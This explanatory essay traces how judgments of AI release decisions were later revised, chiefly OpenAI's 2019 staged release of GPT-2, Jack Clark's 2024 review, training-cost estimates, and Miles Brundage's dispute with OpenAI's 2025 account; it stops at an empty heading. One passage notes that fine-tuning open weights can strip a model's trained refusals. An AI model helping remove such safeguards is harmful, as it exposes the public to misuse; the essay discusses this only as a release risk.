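# How AI Developers and Critics Later Revised Their Judgments of Past Release Decisions

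## Release decisions and how a later judgment of one can be assessed

A release decision is an AI developer's choice of who gets access to a model, in what form and when. The developer can keep the model to itself, share it with a few partners, sell access over the internet, or publish it for anyone to download. People have argued publicly over such choices since at least February 2019, when OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* introduced GPT-2, the first well-known language model that its developer withheld.

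Several people who made release decisions, or attacked them, have since judged them differently. Some of the main cases, by date:

- 2019: OpenAI's handling of GPT-2, which Jack Clark, then on its staff, reviewed in 2024 and the company in 2025.
- 2023: warnings that downloadable models could help people make biological weapons.
- 2023 and 2025: remarks on OpenAI's openness by Ilya Sutskever, its co-founder, and then by Sam Altman, its chief executive.
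- 2026: the developer Anthropic's delay of its model Claude Mythos.

Assessing a change of mind about a release takes some vocabulary and a little arithmetic.

### Forms of access

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model and alter it. In most release decisions, the main choice is whether to let people outside the developer have a copy.

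*The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) places the release options of the preceding five years on a six-level scale from fully closed to fully open. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar scale. A simplified version follows.

| Form of access | What outsiders can do | What the developer can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| No access | At most, read about the model | Anything, including a later release |
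| Partner access | Selected people or organisations use or test the model | End the arrangement, if the weights stayed on its own servers |
| Hosted access | Use the model through a website or app | Watch, limit, change or end use |
| API access | Send requests from their own software, sometimes retrain the model within limits | Watch, limit, change or end use |
| Open weights | Download, run, copy and alter the model | Publish a newer version, but not withdraw the old one |

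API access means using a model on the developer's servers through an application programming interface (API), a channel through which one program uses another. Open weights are weights that anyone may download. People often call models with open weights open source, which usually overstates their openness, because most developers keep the training data and code private, and some, like Meta with its Llama models, attach restrictive licences.

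The last row of the scale differs from the others because the developer can't undo the release. Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, points out that a developer can update its filters, cut off a user or shut the service down only until the weights are public. Websites that host models can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who has kept a copy can pass it on. A developer can therefore open a closed model later but cannot close an open one, and Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, treat this asymmetry as a defining feature of open weights.

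Here, "irreversible" means only that the developer cannot stop future use of the model. Ending API access stops future use but does not undo harm that users have already done. If partners hold the weights themselves, the reversibility of their access depends on how carefully they protect them. In 2022, Stability AI first offered its image generator Stable Diffusion on its own servers and planned to publish the weights later, but according to Solaiman, they leaked after 12 days.

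Loss of control matters because other people can fine-tune a finished model, which means training it further. A medical software developer can use fine-tuning to adapt a model to clinical notes, but someone else can use it to remove the model's trained refusals of harmful requests. Tse and colleagues add that fine-tuning on ordinary data can weaken these safeguards by accident. They also note that the largest open models take so much hardware and skill to run and retrain that the risk of misuse comes mainly from well-resourced groups.

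Withholding a model's weights also has drawbacks. Open weights let researchers examine a model's inner workings, let hospitals or firms keep sensitive data on their own machines, and let people adapt a model to languages that large companies neglect. A developer can end a delay at any time, but releasing the weights later does not recover the research missed in the meantime.

Two practices fall between withholding a model and releasing it in full. In a staged release, the developer publishes larger or more capable versions step by step, checks for harm between steps, and withholds the strongest version while the checks continue. Iterative deployment is OpenAI's term for releasing systems in sequence and learning from real use about their safety and what needs fixing.

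### The risk that a release adds

Uplift is how much better people do at a task with a model than with the other means they have. A model that explains how to pick a lock gives little uplift, and so adds little danger, where any library has a book on the subject. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes a way to calculate the added risk. The developer estimates how much time a novice would need for a harmful project without the model, and how many novices would put in that time. The developer then repeats the estimate with the model available, including the effort of getting around its safeguards. The result is the difference between the two levels of risk.

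The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds to what people could already do without it. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues, 2024) presents a framework for assessing the marginal risk of open models, and finds existing research insufficient to establish it for threats such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. Earlier confident statements about these risks, whether alarmed or reassuring, were based on little measurement.

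The choice of baseline can change how a release is judged. If a developer compares each new open model only with the open models already out, each increase in risk may look small even as the total grows. Ten releases that each add half a percentage point to the yearly chance of some disaster together add about five points. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) makes this objection to comparing one open release with the last, since nobody can take the earlier ones back. A finding that one release added almost no risk may therefore be true but misleading as a judgment of the overall release policy.

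### What a person can revise

A person may revise their judgment of a release because they have changed their mind about a fact concerning the model. They may now believe that it writes less convincing fraud emails than its developers thought, or that an afternoon of fine-tuning removes its refusals. Tests can settle many questions like these.

A forecast of harm or benefit is harder to check because the outcome also depends on what other people do, such as whether criminals use the tool or a rival publishes something equivalent within months. A developer can therefore misjudge the effects of a release even if it correctly assesses everything its model can do.

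People may also revise their judgment of a release because their values have changed. Solaiman sees a basic tension between openness, which spreads power, and closedness, which limits harm, and holds that personal values strongly influence how people decide. Someone who comes to fear the concentration of power more than misuse may have learned nothing new about any model, and no experiment will show which of their two judgments was right.

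People also revise their view of their own interest. A company that once gained users and goodwill from free downloads may find that its competitors now build on them. That is a good reason for a business to change course, but it isn't evidence about danger. Public statements tend to mix the four kinds of revision, and a company whose interest has changed has an obvious motive to say it has discovered something about safety, if it is becoming more closed, or about the benefits of openness, if it is becoming more open.

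### Before and after the event

People can judge a decision ex ante, by what was known when it was made, or ex post, by how things turned out. The two judgments can differ even when nobody has made a mistake.

In an invented case, a developer and the public together lose 2 units of income and research if the developer withholds a model. Releasing it brings a 5% chance of 100 units of harm, and withholding it removes that chance completely. The expected harm of release is 0.05 × 100 = 5 units, which is more than 2, so the developer should withhold the model. But in 95 cases out of 100, release would have done no harm, and a critic looking back would see a loss of 2 units that prevented nothing.

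| Chance of harm (invented) | Expected harm of release | Cost of withholding | Better choice ex ante | Cases in which release would have done no harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5 | 2 | Withhold | 95 in 100 |
| 2% | 2 | 2 | Either | 98 in 100 |
| 1% | 1 | 2 | Release | 99 in 100 |

If the chance of harm is 1% instead, release is the right decision judged in advance, although neither potential loss has changed. In the one case in a hundred where harm follows, the developer will still look reckless. Two people who disagree only about whether the chance is 1% or 5% can reach opposite conclusions.

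The same calculation should account for marginal risk, which is the risk a release adds to what would exist without it. If a rival is about to publish an equally capable model, withholding might only lower the chance of harm from 5% to 4%. Withholding would then prevent 1 unit of expected harm but give up 2 units of benefit, so it would not be justified even if the model is dangerous.

American courts use a similar test for negligence. Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) studied it experimentally in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*. They played 76 Stanford students a recorded hearing on whether a city should pay a drawbridge operator through the winter. The operator would cost $100,000 a year and a flood would cost $1,000,000, so the expense made sense if the yearly chance of a preventable flood exceeded 10%. Of the students who heard this as a planning question, 24% chose to hire the operator. The others heard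 nearly identical evidence as a trial after a flood, with instructions to judge by what the city knew beforehand, and 56.9% decided that the city should have hired the operator. About half of this second group also heard a warning about hindsight, which made no significant difference.

Baron and Hershey (1988), in *Outcome bias in decision evaluation*, had found a similar effect when they held the odds constant. Twenty students rated a physician's decision to perform a heart operation with an 8% risk of death, on a scale from −3 to 3. The average rating was 0.85 when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart-surgery cases with 692 people, each of whom read only one outcome, and found a larger effect. It appeared even among participants who said that outcomes should not count. None of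 these people were judging an AI release, and the bad outcomes made a risk look careless, whereas an uneventful outcome makes a precaution look excessive. The experiments give good reason to suspect that hindsight distorts judgments of releases, but they don't measure how much it distorts any particular one.

Outcomes can still help in judging a decision, and Baron and Hershey describe two legitimate ways to use them. A bad result may be a clue to what the decision-maker knew, which matters for AI developers because they hold test results that outsiders never see. Results from a series of similar decisions can also correct the estimated odds.

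The second use needs many cases. Suppose an observer of the invented case finds a 5% and a 1% chance of disaster equally plausible. The average is 3%, above the break-even point of 2%, so the observer favours caution. One harmless release shifts the even odds only to about 51 to 49 in favour of the lower figure, and the average would fall below 2% only after 27 harmless releases of comparable models. A single disaster would shift the even odds to 5 to 1 in favour of the higher figure. Successive AI models are also seldom comparable, because later ones can usually do more.

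### The missing counterfactual

A counterfactual is what would have happened had the decision gone the other way. *Statistics and Causal Inference* (Holland, 1986) defines the effect of a treatment on a single case *u* as the difference between two results, *Y*ₜ(*u*) − *Y*꜀(*u*), where *t* is the treatment and *c* is the alternative. For a release decision, *u* is the world on the day of the decision, *t* is withholding the model and *c* is releasing it. Nobody can observe both results for the same case, because only one of the two options is carried out.

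If no harm follows a delay, the danger may never have existed, or the delay may have helped by giving people time to repair software or learn to recognise machine-written text. The absence of harm alone doesn't show whether the delay was too cautious or worked. In the invented case, withholding prevents the harm whether its chance was 5% or 1%, so a year without harm is equally likely under both estimates and favours neither.

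Holland describes two partial solutions to the problem, both of which rest on assumptions that nobody can test. One is to assume that similar cases behave alike and look, for instance, at a comparable model that another developer published. The other is to average over many cases, some treated and some not. Averaging is hard to apply to frontier models because there are few of them and their developers do not choose at random which to withhold. Even a later release of the same model is an imperfect check, because by then defences have improved and rivals have caught up.

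After an open release, observers can at least see some of what follows. By the arithmetic above, the absence of widespread catastrophic misuse so far is weak evidence of safety. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) holds that it is no evidence, which slightly overstates the case. The evidence applies more to the models already published than to their successors. It is also provisional, since the weights stay in circulation and their developer cannot see what people do with them. Even when someone does cause harm with a released model, they might have managed as well with another tool, so assessing the release still depends on what would have happened without it.

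### Four questions for each case

1. **What did the person judge at the time?** "This model is dangerous", "we should wait six months" and "developers should get used to caution" are separate claims, and a later event may bear on only one of them.
2. **What does the person say now?** The new statement may concern a different claim from the old one, or a newer and more capable model. In that case the two can both be true, and there may be no reversal at all.
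3. **What evidence does the person cite?** A test result, a record of misuse and a quiet year differ greatly in weight. It also matters whether the evidence was available at the time: if it was, it can count against the original decision, and if it was not, it bears mainly on the next one.
4. **What else had changed for the speaker?** A new employer, a stronger competitor or a product to sell does not make the later judgment false. It does offer another explanation for the change, and the cited evidence then has to be good enough to persuade someone whose circumstances stayed the same. People who refuse to revise face this question too, since an interest that has not moved can hold a judgment in place.

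## Jack Clark's 2024 review of the decision to withhold GPT-2

Jack Clark was OpenAI's policy director in February 2019, when the company announced its language model GPT-2 and declined to publish the full version. He left in December 2020 and became a co-founder of Anthropic, a competing developer. In June 2024 he reviewed the decision in his newsletter, Import AI. He concluded that OpenAI had correctly identified the kinds of misuse but had misjudged when they would arrive and how much they would matter. He also suspected that withholding the model had encouraged other people to copy it. OpenAI gave its own account of the decision in 2025, which Miles Brundage, another member of the 2019 team, disputed.

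### What OpenAI withheld, and for how long

OpenAI trained GPT-2 to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of text from 8 million web pages. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters. Given an opening sentence or two, it could write several paragraphs of fairly coherent prose, though this usually took a few tries. On subjects common in its training text, such as Brexit, it produced reasonable samples about half the time. Some of the worse samples described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

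In its announcement of 14 February 2019, OpenAI listed four malicious uses that it could imagine:

- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating people online
- automating abusive or fake posts on social media
- automating spam and phishing, meaning messages that trick people into giving up passwords or money

OpenAI published a much smaller version of GPT-2, with code for generating text from it. It withheld the training data, the training code and the full model's weights.

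OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was "not sure that it is the right decision today", and acknowledged that some researchers could reproduce the model. It hoped to limit how many organisations would do so at first, and to give AI researchers time to discuss how they should publish such systems. A later finding that GPT-2 was harmless would therefore count against OpenAI's fear of misuse, but not necessarily against its wish to make such discussions a habit among researchers.

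In May the company turned the arrangement into a staged release.

| Month in 2019 | Version that OpenAI published | Who had the full model |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million parameters | OpenAI |
| May | 355 million | OpenAI and selected research partners |
| August | 774 million | The same, until two former Brown University students published a copy of their own |
| November | 1.5 billion | Anyone |

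OpenAI at first gave the sizes of the three smaller versions as 117, 345 and 762 million parameters and later corrected them, so accounts of the episode differ on these numbers. It released the full model on 5 November 2019, as the technology news site Synced (2019) reported that day. Other groups had published larger language models by then, but OpenAI said it had kept to its schedule to give the field one complete staged release to learn from.

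### What OpenAI had found by November 2019

Over the nine months, OpenAI and its partners studied whether people believed GPT-2's output, whether software could detect it, and whether anyone was misusing it.

Sarah Kreps and Miles McCain of Cornell University tested whether readers believed GPT-2's writing. In an early test, a person picked out the better samples, and 72% of one group of readers judged the resulting articles credible, compared with 83% for real *New York Times* articles. OpenAI wrote in August that such results made it more cautious about releasing language models. In a follow-up, Kreps and McCain replaced the human selector with a script, which is closer to how a spammer would work, and asked readers to rate the text's credibility out of 10. The 355-million-parameter version scored 6.07, the 774-million version 6.72 and the full model 6.91.

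The full model scored 0.84 points higher than the May version but only 0.19 points higher than the version OpenAI had released in August. OpenAI treated the smaller difference as a reason to publish. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI's main report on the episode, offers a partial explanation for why the scores were so close. Larger versions made fewer factual errors, but readers tended to excuse errors in a story that seemed plausible.

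OpenAI's best detector recognised text from the full model with about 95% accuracy, which the company considered too low for use on its own. In August it had said that a working system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy. For example, suppose a website receives 10,000 articles, 100 of them machine-written, and the detector is right 95% of the time about both kinds. It will catch 95 of the machine-written articles but also flag 495 human ones, so only 16% of the articles it flags will be machine-written. At 99.9% accuracy, about 91% would be. Fine-tuning made detection even harder. The accuracy of one of OpenAI's simpler detectors dropped to 76% after the company further trained the language model on Amazon reviews.

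Researchers at the Middlebury Institute's centre on terrorism and extremism fine-tuned GPT-2 on texts from four ideologies, including white supremacy and jihadist Islamism, and it produced propaganda largely consistent with each. This showed that extremists could use the model, but OpenAI found no strong evidence that they had. Its staff monitored public websites and forums with a history of disinformation or organised hatred, and saw some talk of using GPT-2 for spam and phishing but no code and no sign of progress. Solaiman and colleagues attributed this talk, which had declined by mid-May, to the media attention that followed OpenAI's announcement.

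This monitoring had obvious gaps. OpenAI could not see what governments or well-organised criminals were doing, though it knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2. For the first six months, the public had only the smaller versions, so the absence of misuse was poor evidence about the full model. It still changed some minds at OpenAI. Clark's change of mind about timing began in 2019, when Solaiman and colleagues, including Clark, wrote that threats from less skilled attackers were "not as immediate as we previously thought".

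### Objections at the time

Many researchers had objected within a day. Howard (2019), in *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2*, wrote that academics who worked on language reacted mostly negatively. They complained that the model was nothing special and that OpenAI had no reason to withhold it except publicity. These complaints are slightly at odds with the anger about access. If GPT-2 was unremarkable, publishing it would have done little harm, but researchers also lost little by not having it.

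The online magazine The Gradient published arguments on both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* accused the company of ending its "love affair with open source", while *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended withholding the model, arguing that fake media had never been so easy to make and that people had never relied so much on social media for the truth. MIT Technology Review's *OpenAI has released the largest version yet of its fake-news-spewing AI* reported in August 2019 that researchers were still divided, with some seeing the decision to withhold it as a smart precaution and others as a publicity stunt.

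A more substantial objection came from Rowan Zellers, lead author of Grover, a model built by a team at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI to generate and detect fake news. *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, Shevlane's Oxford doctoral thesis, which draws on 42 interviews with AI researchers, quotes Zellers as saying that "the biggest danger is not releasing it". Zellers argued that researchers who could not study the large models would have no defence when an adversary built one. OpenAI's four research partnerships only partly addressed this, since everyone else still lacked access and each agreement took a lot of work to negotiate.

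Some also questioned whether one company's restraint could have much effect. *Pretrained AI Models* (2019) called OpenAI's self-regulation "rather limited" and noted that a student had already reported reproducing GPT-2. According to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*, Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the staged release was of little use for the same reason but might be valuable as a precedent.

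### What Clark concluded

In *Import AI 375*, Clark (2024) recalls that his colleagues had noticed capability rising steadily with model size, so they were thinking about GPT-2's successors as well as GPT-2 itself. Five years later, he judged that every misuse on the February list had happened, but mostly with much better systems released long afterwards. The misuses the team had thought imminent and significant turned out to be further off and, at least up to 2024, less significant.

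OpenAI gave no dates in its announcement, so nobody can score it as a forecast. Clark's account of what the team expected is still good evidence, since he was there and the admission is unflattering to him. It also agrees with what Solaiman and colleagues wrote in 2019. His judgment of severity is much less well supported. He writes that "the internet still has integrity", but this is an impression, and he gives no count of frauds, fake accounts or propaganda campaigns.

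He adds that the most disruptive use of language models has probably been producing low-grade text to make money online, a use OpenAI did not list. This is somewhat hard on his old team, since spam was on the February list, and by November Solaiman and colleagues had named monetary gain as a motive and tools for web spam as a likely product. They did not foresee that most of this text would come from people with no malicious purpose, who were responding to what websites and search engines pay for.

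Clark also thinks the team pictured the wrong sort of culprit. They asked what an evil OpenAI would do with the technology, but few organisations have such skill, and abuse became common only when interfaces such as ChatGPT made the models very easy to use. Solaiman and colleagues had also warned that a simple public interface could put misuse within reach of unskilled people, and that its timing was hard to predict. This complicates the usual worry about open weights, because OpenAI hosts ChatGPT itself, so at least some of the annoying or disruptive use Clark describes came through the more controllable form of access. He also mentions Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator that people abused more once others had built simple interfaces for it.

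From all this he draws five lessons for people who work on AI policy:

1. Being able to imagine a technical possibility does not enable anyone to forecast when it will arrive or how severe it will be.
2. People inside an AI laboratory are bad at predicting what people outside it will do, because they generalise from themselves and their peers.
3. Strong claims demand strong evidence. OpenAI backed its warning about fake news with a study, but it ran no experiment on impersonation, for example.
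4. Anyone who breaks a norm because of an imagined future should expect a reaction. Clark suspects that fewer people would have replicated GPT-2 if OpenAI had simply published it.
5. Controlling the future is difficult, because the cost of training a model like GPT-2 fell more than a hundredfold in five years.

The third lesson is the strongest criticism of OpenAI's February 2019 decision. Nobody could have known then how the next five years would go, but the company could have tested whether GPT-2 helped a person impersonate someone or write phishing emails before announcing that it might. Clark himself says the missing experiments made OpenAI's reasoning harder to trust. Anthropic published far more test evidence when it withheld Claude Mythos in 2026. The first two lessons are sound advice about forecasting, but someone who cannot predict how severe a harm will be also cannot predict that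 it will be mild.

### The cost of training GPT-2

Clark supports his fifth lesson with a sum that he calls napkin maths. He starts from a public estimate that GPT-2 cost about $50,000 to train in 2019 and doubles it to $100,000 to be conservative. For 2024 he arrives at $250, and doubles that to $500. Since he doubles both numbers, the ratio stays the same:

$100,000 ÷ $500 = 200, and the fifth root of 200 is about 2.9.

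On his figures, then, the cost fell 200-fold in five years, or about 2.9-fold a year.

Two other estimates support the starting figure without the doubling. Andrej Karpathy, an AI researcher and founding member of OpenAI, calculates in *Beating GPT-2 for <<$100* (2026) that training the full 1.5-billion-parameter model originally cost about $43,000, based on 32 chips running for 168 hours at $8 per chip per hour. In August 2019, Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues put the cost of their own full-size copy at about $50,000 in *OpenGPT-2*.

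Clark's 2024 figure was probably too low. In July of that year, a month after his essay, Karpathy reproduced the full model in 24 hours for $672 on one machine with eight Nvidia H100 chips, according to Best of AI's *Let's reproduce GPT-2 (1.6B)* (2024). Compared with $43,000, that is a 64-fold drop in cost, or about 2.2-fold a year. Karpathy had not fully tuned the software, so a cheaper run may have been possible.

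Willison (2024), in *GPT-2 five years later*, a short commentary on Clark's essay, gives a much lower price of around $20 for training a "GPT-2 class" model. That price is for the smallest version, with 124 million parameters, which Karpathy's software could train in 90 minutes, as Willison (2024) had noted the week before. Hobbyists' speed records are also for this small version. *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months* traces the record from 45 minutes in early 2024 to 2 minutes and 20 seconds, which costs less than a dollar at $24 an hour for the machine. These prices aren't comparable to the $43,000 figure, which is for a model twelve times the size.

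The most recent figures for the full model are from 2026. In January, Karpathy spent about three hours and $73 training a model that beat the original's score on CORE, a combined measure of 22 tests. Willison (2026) quotes him as saying that the cost had fallen 600-fold over seven years, or about 2.5-fold a year. By 14 March, the best time on the project's leaderboard had dropped to 1.65 hours, according to RepoPilot, a site that summarises code repositories. At the same rate of $24 an hour, that run would cost about $40.

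| Date | Model | Training cost | Fall from $43,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Full GPT-2, 1.5 billion parameters | $43,000 | |
| May 2024 | Smallest GPT-2, 124 million parameters | $20 | Not comparable |
| June 2024 | Full GPT-2, Clark's estimate | $250 to $500 | 86- to 172-fold |
| July 2024 | Full GPT-2, Karpathy's run | $672 | 64-fold |
| January 2026 | Newer design that beats full GPT-2's test score | $73 | About 590-fold |
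| March 2026 | Newer design that beats full GPT-2's test score | About $40 | About 1,075-fold |

The last row works out at about 2.7-fold a year since February 2019, close to Clark's rate. All the figures leave out salaries and failed experiments. The 2026 models match GPT-2's test performance but not its design, and Karpathy could use seven years of other people's published methods. This hardly matters for Clark's argument, because someone who wants a model as good as GPT-2 can use those methods too.

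GPT-2 was hard to contain because it was cheap from the start, so the calculation proves less about the release decision than Clark suggests. He writes that nobody can control a technology whose cost falls this quickly, which is surely right over decades, but OpenAI withheld the full model for nine months. Falling 2.5-fold a year, the cost of training it would have halved in that time, from $43,000 to about $22,000, and a small company could have afforded either sum. The two people who published a copy in August got their computing time free from Google.

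Withholding the weights of an expensive model could delay access for longer. If a model costs $100 million to train and that cost falls 2.5-fold a year, it takes about seven and a half years to reach $100,000. Provided that no richer rival published an equivalent, the developer could keep the model out of most people's hands for several years, but not permanently.

### Whether withholding provoked copies

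Clark's other testable claim is that OpenAI's decision prompted some of the copying. He names three projects that he thinks people undertook or published partly to correct OpenAI's departure from the norm: Grover, OpenGPT-2 and CTRL, a model from the software company Salesforce. Connor Leahy, then an undergraduate in Germany, also announced a copy in June 2019 but decided not to publish it after talking with other researchers.

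| Project | What its makers published in 2019 | Known purpose or motive |
|---|---|---|
| Grover | Smaller models and training code in May, the largest model in September | To study and detect machine-written fake news |
| Leahy's copy | No full-size model | Technical curiosity, distrust of OpenAI, the appeal of something off limits |
| OpenGPT-2 | A full-size model in August | To show that copying was easy, and to help others detect generated text |
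| CTRL | A 1.6-billion-parameter model in September | To give users more control over the text |

Leahy's testimony supports Clark most directly. He told Shevlane that OpenAI had made GPT-2 into a myth, and that putting something off limits makes it "more enticing". Gokaslan and colleagues also responded openly to the withholding, writing that OpenAI's strategy depended on the model being hard to replicate, and that two master's students with no experience of language modelling had replicated it. Neither project would have had much point if the weights had been available in February.

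The other two are less clear. Zellers disagreed with OpenAI's policy, but his team wanted a model specialised in news and would have needed to train one in any case. Salesforce was working on a known weakness of GPT-2, that users could not easily steer it. Shevlane adds that researchers have strong incentives to publish on a fashionable subject, and that claiming a model is dangerous encourages them to study the danger. GPT-2 would have attracted much of that attention even if OpenAI had published the weights in February with the same warnings.

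There is also evidence that withholding GPT-2 discouraged others from publishing their models. In August, OpenAI reported that it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and none had released a full-size version by then. Hugging Face, a language software company, withheld its own large model. Zellers did not consider Grover dangerous but withheld the largest version for four months, partly because publishing it might "rub people the wrong way". Shevlane judges the staged release "a partial success" because an estimated four to seven months passed before a malicious person could download something similar to the full model.

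That delay exposes a weakness in Clark's measure, the number of replications. If OpenAI had published everything on 14 February, there might have been no replications, but anybody could have had the model that afternoon. Withholding it may well have led to more replications and still have kept the full model from the public until August. The number of replications would count against the policy only if the work on them also brought forward more capable models or made researchers more hostile to caution the next time. Either is possible, and Clark's remark about people wanting to "prove us wrong" hints at the second.

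The available evidence cannot settle whether withholding GPT-2 led researchers to make more copies of it. Solaiman and colleagues admit that OpenAI was largely unable to learn how other groups' replication efforts were going, so even the number of copies is uncertain. The number that researchers would have made after an open release is unknowable, and no comparable release helps to estimate it. Clark calls his view a suspicion, which is about the right strength. The accounts of people who discussed their motives make it likely that the withholding provoked at least one publicly available copy, but they do not show that it made GPT-2 available sooner.

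### How his views on policy changed

Clark wrote the essay partly because he heard the arguments of 2019 again in the debates of 2024, now about much larger models and with laws at stake. He had been an early proponent of regulating the training of large models, as Willison notes. By June 2024 he found himself increasingly at odds with several proposals:

- requiring a licence to develop AI systems
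- making it harder and more expensive to deploy large open models
- halting AI development worldwide for a period
- creating new government bodies whose compliance rules would slow deployment

Clark grants that such ideas have merits and address real problems, but he objects that their supporters justify them by confidently predicting one particular future, as OpenAI did with GPT-2. He now prefers a few measures that would be useful in any future.

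GPT-2 gives this shift only limited support. It is a single premature alarm about a model that was weak by 2024 standards, and a regulator might reasonably reply that early alarms do little harm when the delay is nine months. Clark relies at least as much on a separate argument about government. He writes that states seldom give up powers once they have them, so any authority they acquire over AI today is a minimum for the future. People who fear open weights reason in the same way about a release that nobody can undo. Clark's version is too absolute, since governments do sometimes give up powers. The United States deregulated airline fares in 1978 and later abolished the board that had controlled them. Still, his argument includes a lasting downside to caution that was absent from the 2019 announcement.

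Clark's move to Anthropic might explain part of his change of mind. Licensing would have bound Anthropic, so he had an interest in opposing it, although a licence can also protect an established company from newcomers. Self-interest is a weaker explanation for his doubts about restricting open models, because Anthropic sold access to closed models and would have benefited from restrictions on free alternatives.

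Clark also did not rule out regulation. He wrote that governments might have to take significant action if models kept improving as he expected, and that he was unsure whether anyone had properly assessed the downsides of such action.

Clark still defended one recommendation from 2019 without reservation, that governments should monitor the spread and social effects of AI and measure how its capabilities progress. He had kept pressing for this in testimony to Congress and in calls for more funding for NIST, the American standards agency. He thought much of the disagreement over AI policy came from different assumptions about how soon particular capabilities would arrive. Such measurement could have supplied some of the experiments that Clark now thinks OpenAI should have run, though the company could not have used it in February 2019 to find out whether criminals would take up GPT-2.

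## OpenAI's 2025 account of GPT-2 and Miles Brundage's objection

In early March 2025, OpenAI wrote that it had been so careful with GPT-2 because of a belief about how AI would develop, which it said it no longer held. Clark had instead blamed the team's poor forecasts of misuse. Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI who had worked on the GPT-2 release, replied within days that the belief had played no part in the decision. The documents from 2019 mostly support him.

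### From a single jump to gradual progress

OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment* is mainly about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can match people across most tasks. The company wrote that it used to expect AGI to arrive in a single moment, when its systems would go from solving toy problems to changing the world. It now sees the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems.

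OpenAI's case for iterative deployment depends on AI progress being gradual. If AGI arrives in a single jump, a developer can learn little from its current models, because the one that matters will be quite unlike them. It can only practice by treating weak models as though they were dangerous, which OpenAI wrote that it had done with GPT-2. If progress is gradual, each model resembles the next, so a developer can learn how to make the next one safe by watching people use the present one, and the public has time to adapt. OpenAI concluded that in a world of gradual progress, "deployment aids rather than opposes safety".

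The argument works only if successive models are similar. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, told Fortune that iterative deployment works best when a developer releases models often and changes little each time, and he doubted that OpenAI's models would always be that similar (Nolan, 2025, *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*).

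*A response to OpenAI's "How we think about safety and alignment"*, published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of human extinction from AI, makes the related point that continuous progress might be predictable and still leave people little time to adapt. Forecasters call progress continuous when it follows the existing trend, however steep that trend is. OpenAI itself expected the world after AGI to differ from today's more than today's does from the 1500s, and expected the transformation to begin within a few years.

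The MIRI response also criticizes OpenAI for never explaining how or why it changed its mind about the pace of progress. The closest OpenAI's document comes to an explanation is a remark that models have grown steadily more useful over the years. That is some evidence about the pace of progress, but not about what OpenAI believed in February 2019. OpenAI cites no misuse data, test results or internal records in its passage on GPT-2.

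### Two versions of the passage

OpenAI changed the passage soon after publishing it. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quoted it at length in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, and the text he quoted differs from the current page in three places.

| Subject | Text that Mowshowitz quoted | Current text |
|---|---|---|
| How much caution | "disproportionate to their apparent power" | "outsized caution relative to their apparent power" |
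| How caution relates to the expected jump | Expecting a jump "leads to" such caution | In a world with a jump, "safety lessons come from" such caution |
| What OpenAI did with GPT-2 | "didn't release the model" | "initially didn't release the model" |

Brundage also put "disproportionate" in quotation marks when he replied on 5 March. TechCrunch's *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead criticizes the company for ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history*, which reported his reply, already quoted "outsized", as did Nolan in Fortune on 7 March. Both articles end the quotation before the clause about the release, so they don't show when OpenAI added "initially". The company also reworded a sentence about social tensions and inequality elsewhere in the document.

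The new wording is milder and more accurate. It replaces "disproportionate", which means too much, with "outsized", which may only mean a lot, and OpenAI now allows that such caution can teach something. The word "initially" corrects a misleading sentence, since OpenAI had published the full model by November 2019. In both versions, however, the company attributes its caution to an expected jump, the claim that Brundage most directly denied.

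### Brundage's reply

According to Nolan, Brundage praised the "bulk" of the document but objected to its history of GPT-2. He wrote that the model's release "was 100% consistent" with iterative deployment and foreshadowed it, because OpenAI published the model in increments and shared lessons at each step. He added that many security experts had thanked the company for its caution.

He then asked which part of this had depended on thinking that AGI would arrive suddenly, and answered: "None of it."

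In his third argument, quoted by TechCrunch, Brundage asked for evidence that the caution was disproportionate given what OpenAI knew at the time. He thought that, in hindsight, an immediate release would probably have been fine, but "that doesn't mean it was responsible to YOLO it" (slang for taking a reckless chance).

This last argument is sound, and OpenAI doesn't answer it in the passage. To show that the caution was excessive at the time, the company would need to point to something it knew in February 2019, or could easily have found out, that made serious misuse unlikely. Clark's complaint that the team had not run enough experiments doesn't provide that evidence. Without a test of whether GPT-2 helped people impersonate someone, OpenAI had equally weak grounds for calling the model dangerous or safe.

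Brundage's remark about grateful security experts is harder to assess because he didn't name any. In 2019, even outsiders who favoured caution were divided. Oren Etzioni then headed the Allen Institute for AI, which had released its own model, Grover, in stages. He told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the attempt at a gradual process but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted".

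OpenAI and Brundage both had something to gain from their versions of events. OpenAI was losing billions of dollars a year, and TechCrunch notes that Altman had promised to bring some releases forward after the Chinese company DeepSeek narrowed OpenAI's lead. The theory that deployment helps safety suited a company in that position. Brundage was defending a decision he had helped make. Statements they and their colleagues made in 2019 are better evidence than either recollection.

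### The reasons OpenAI gave in 2019

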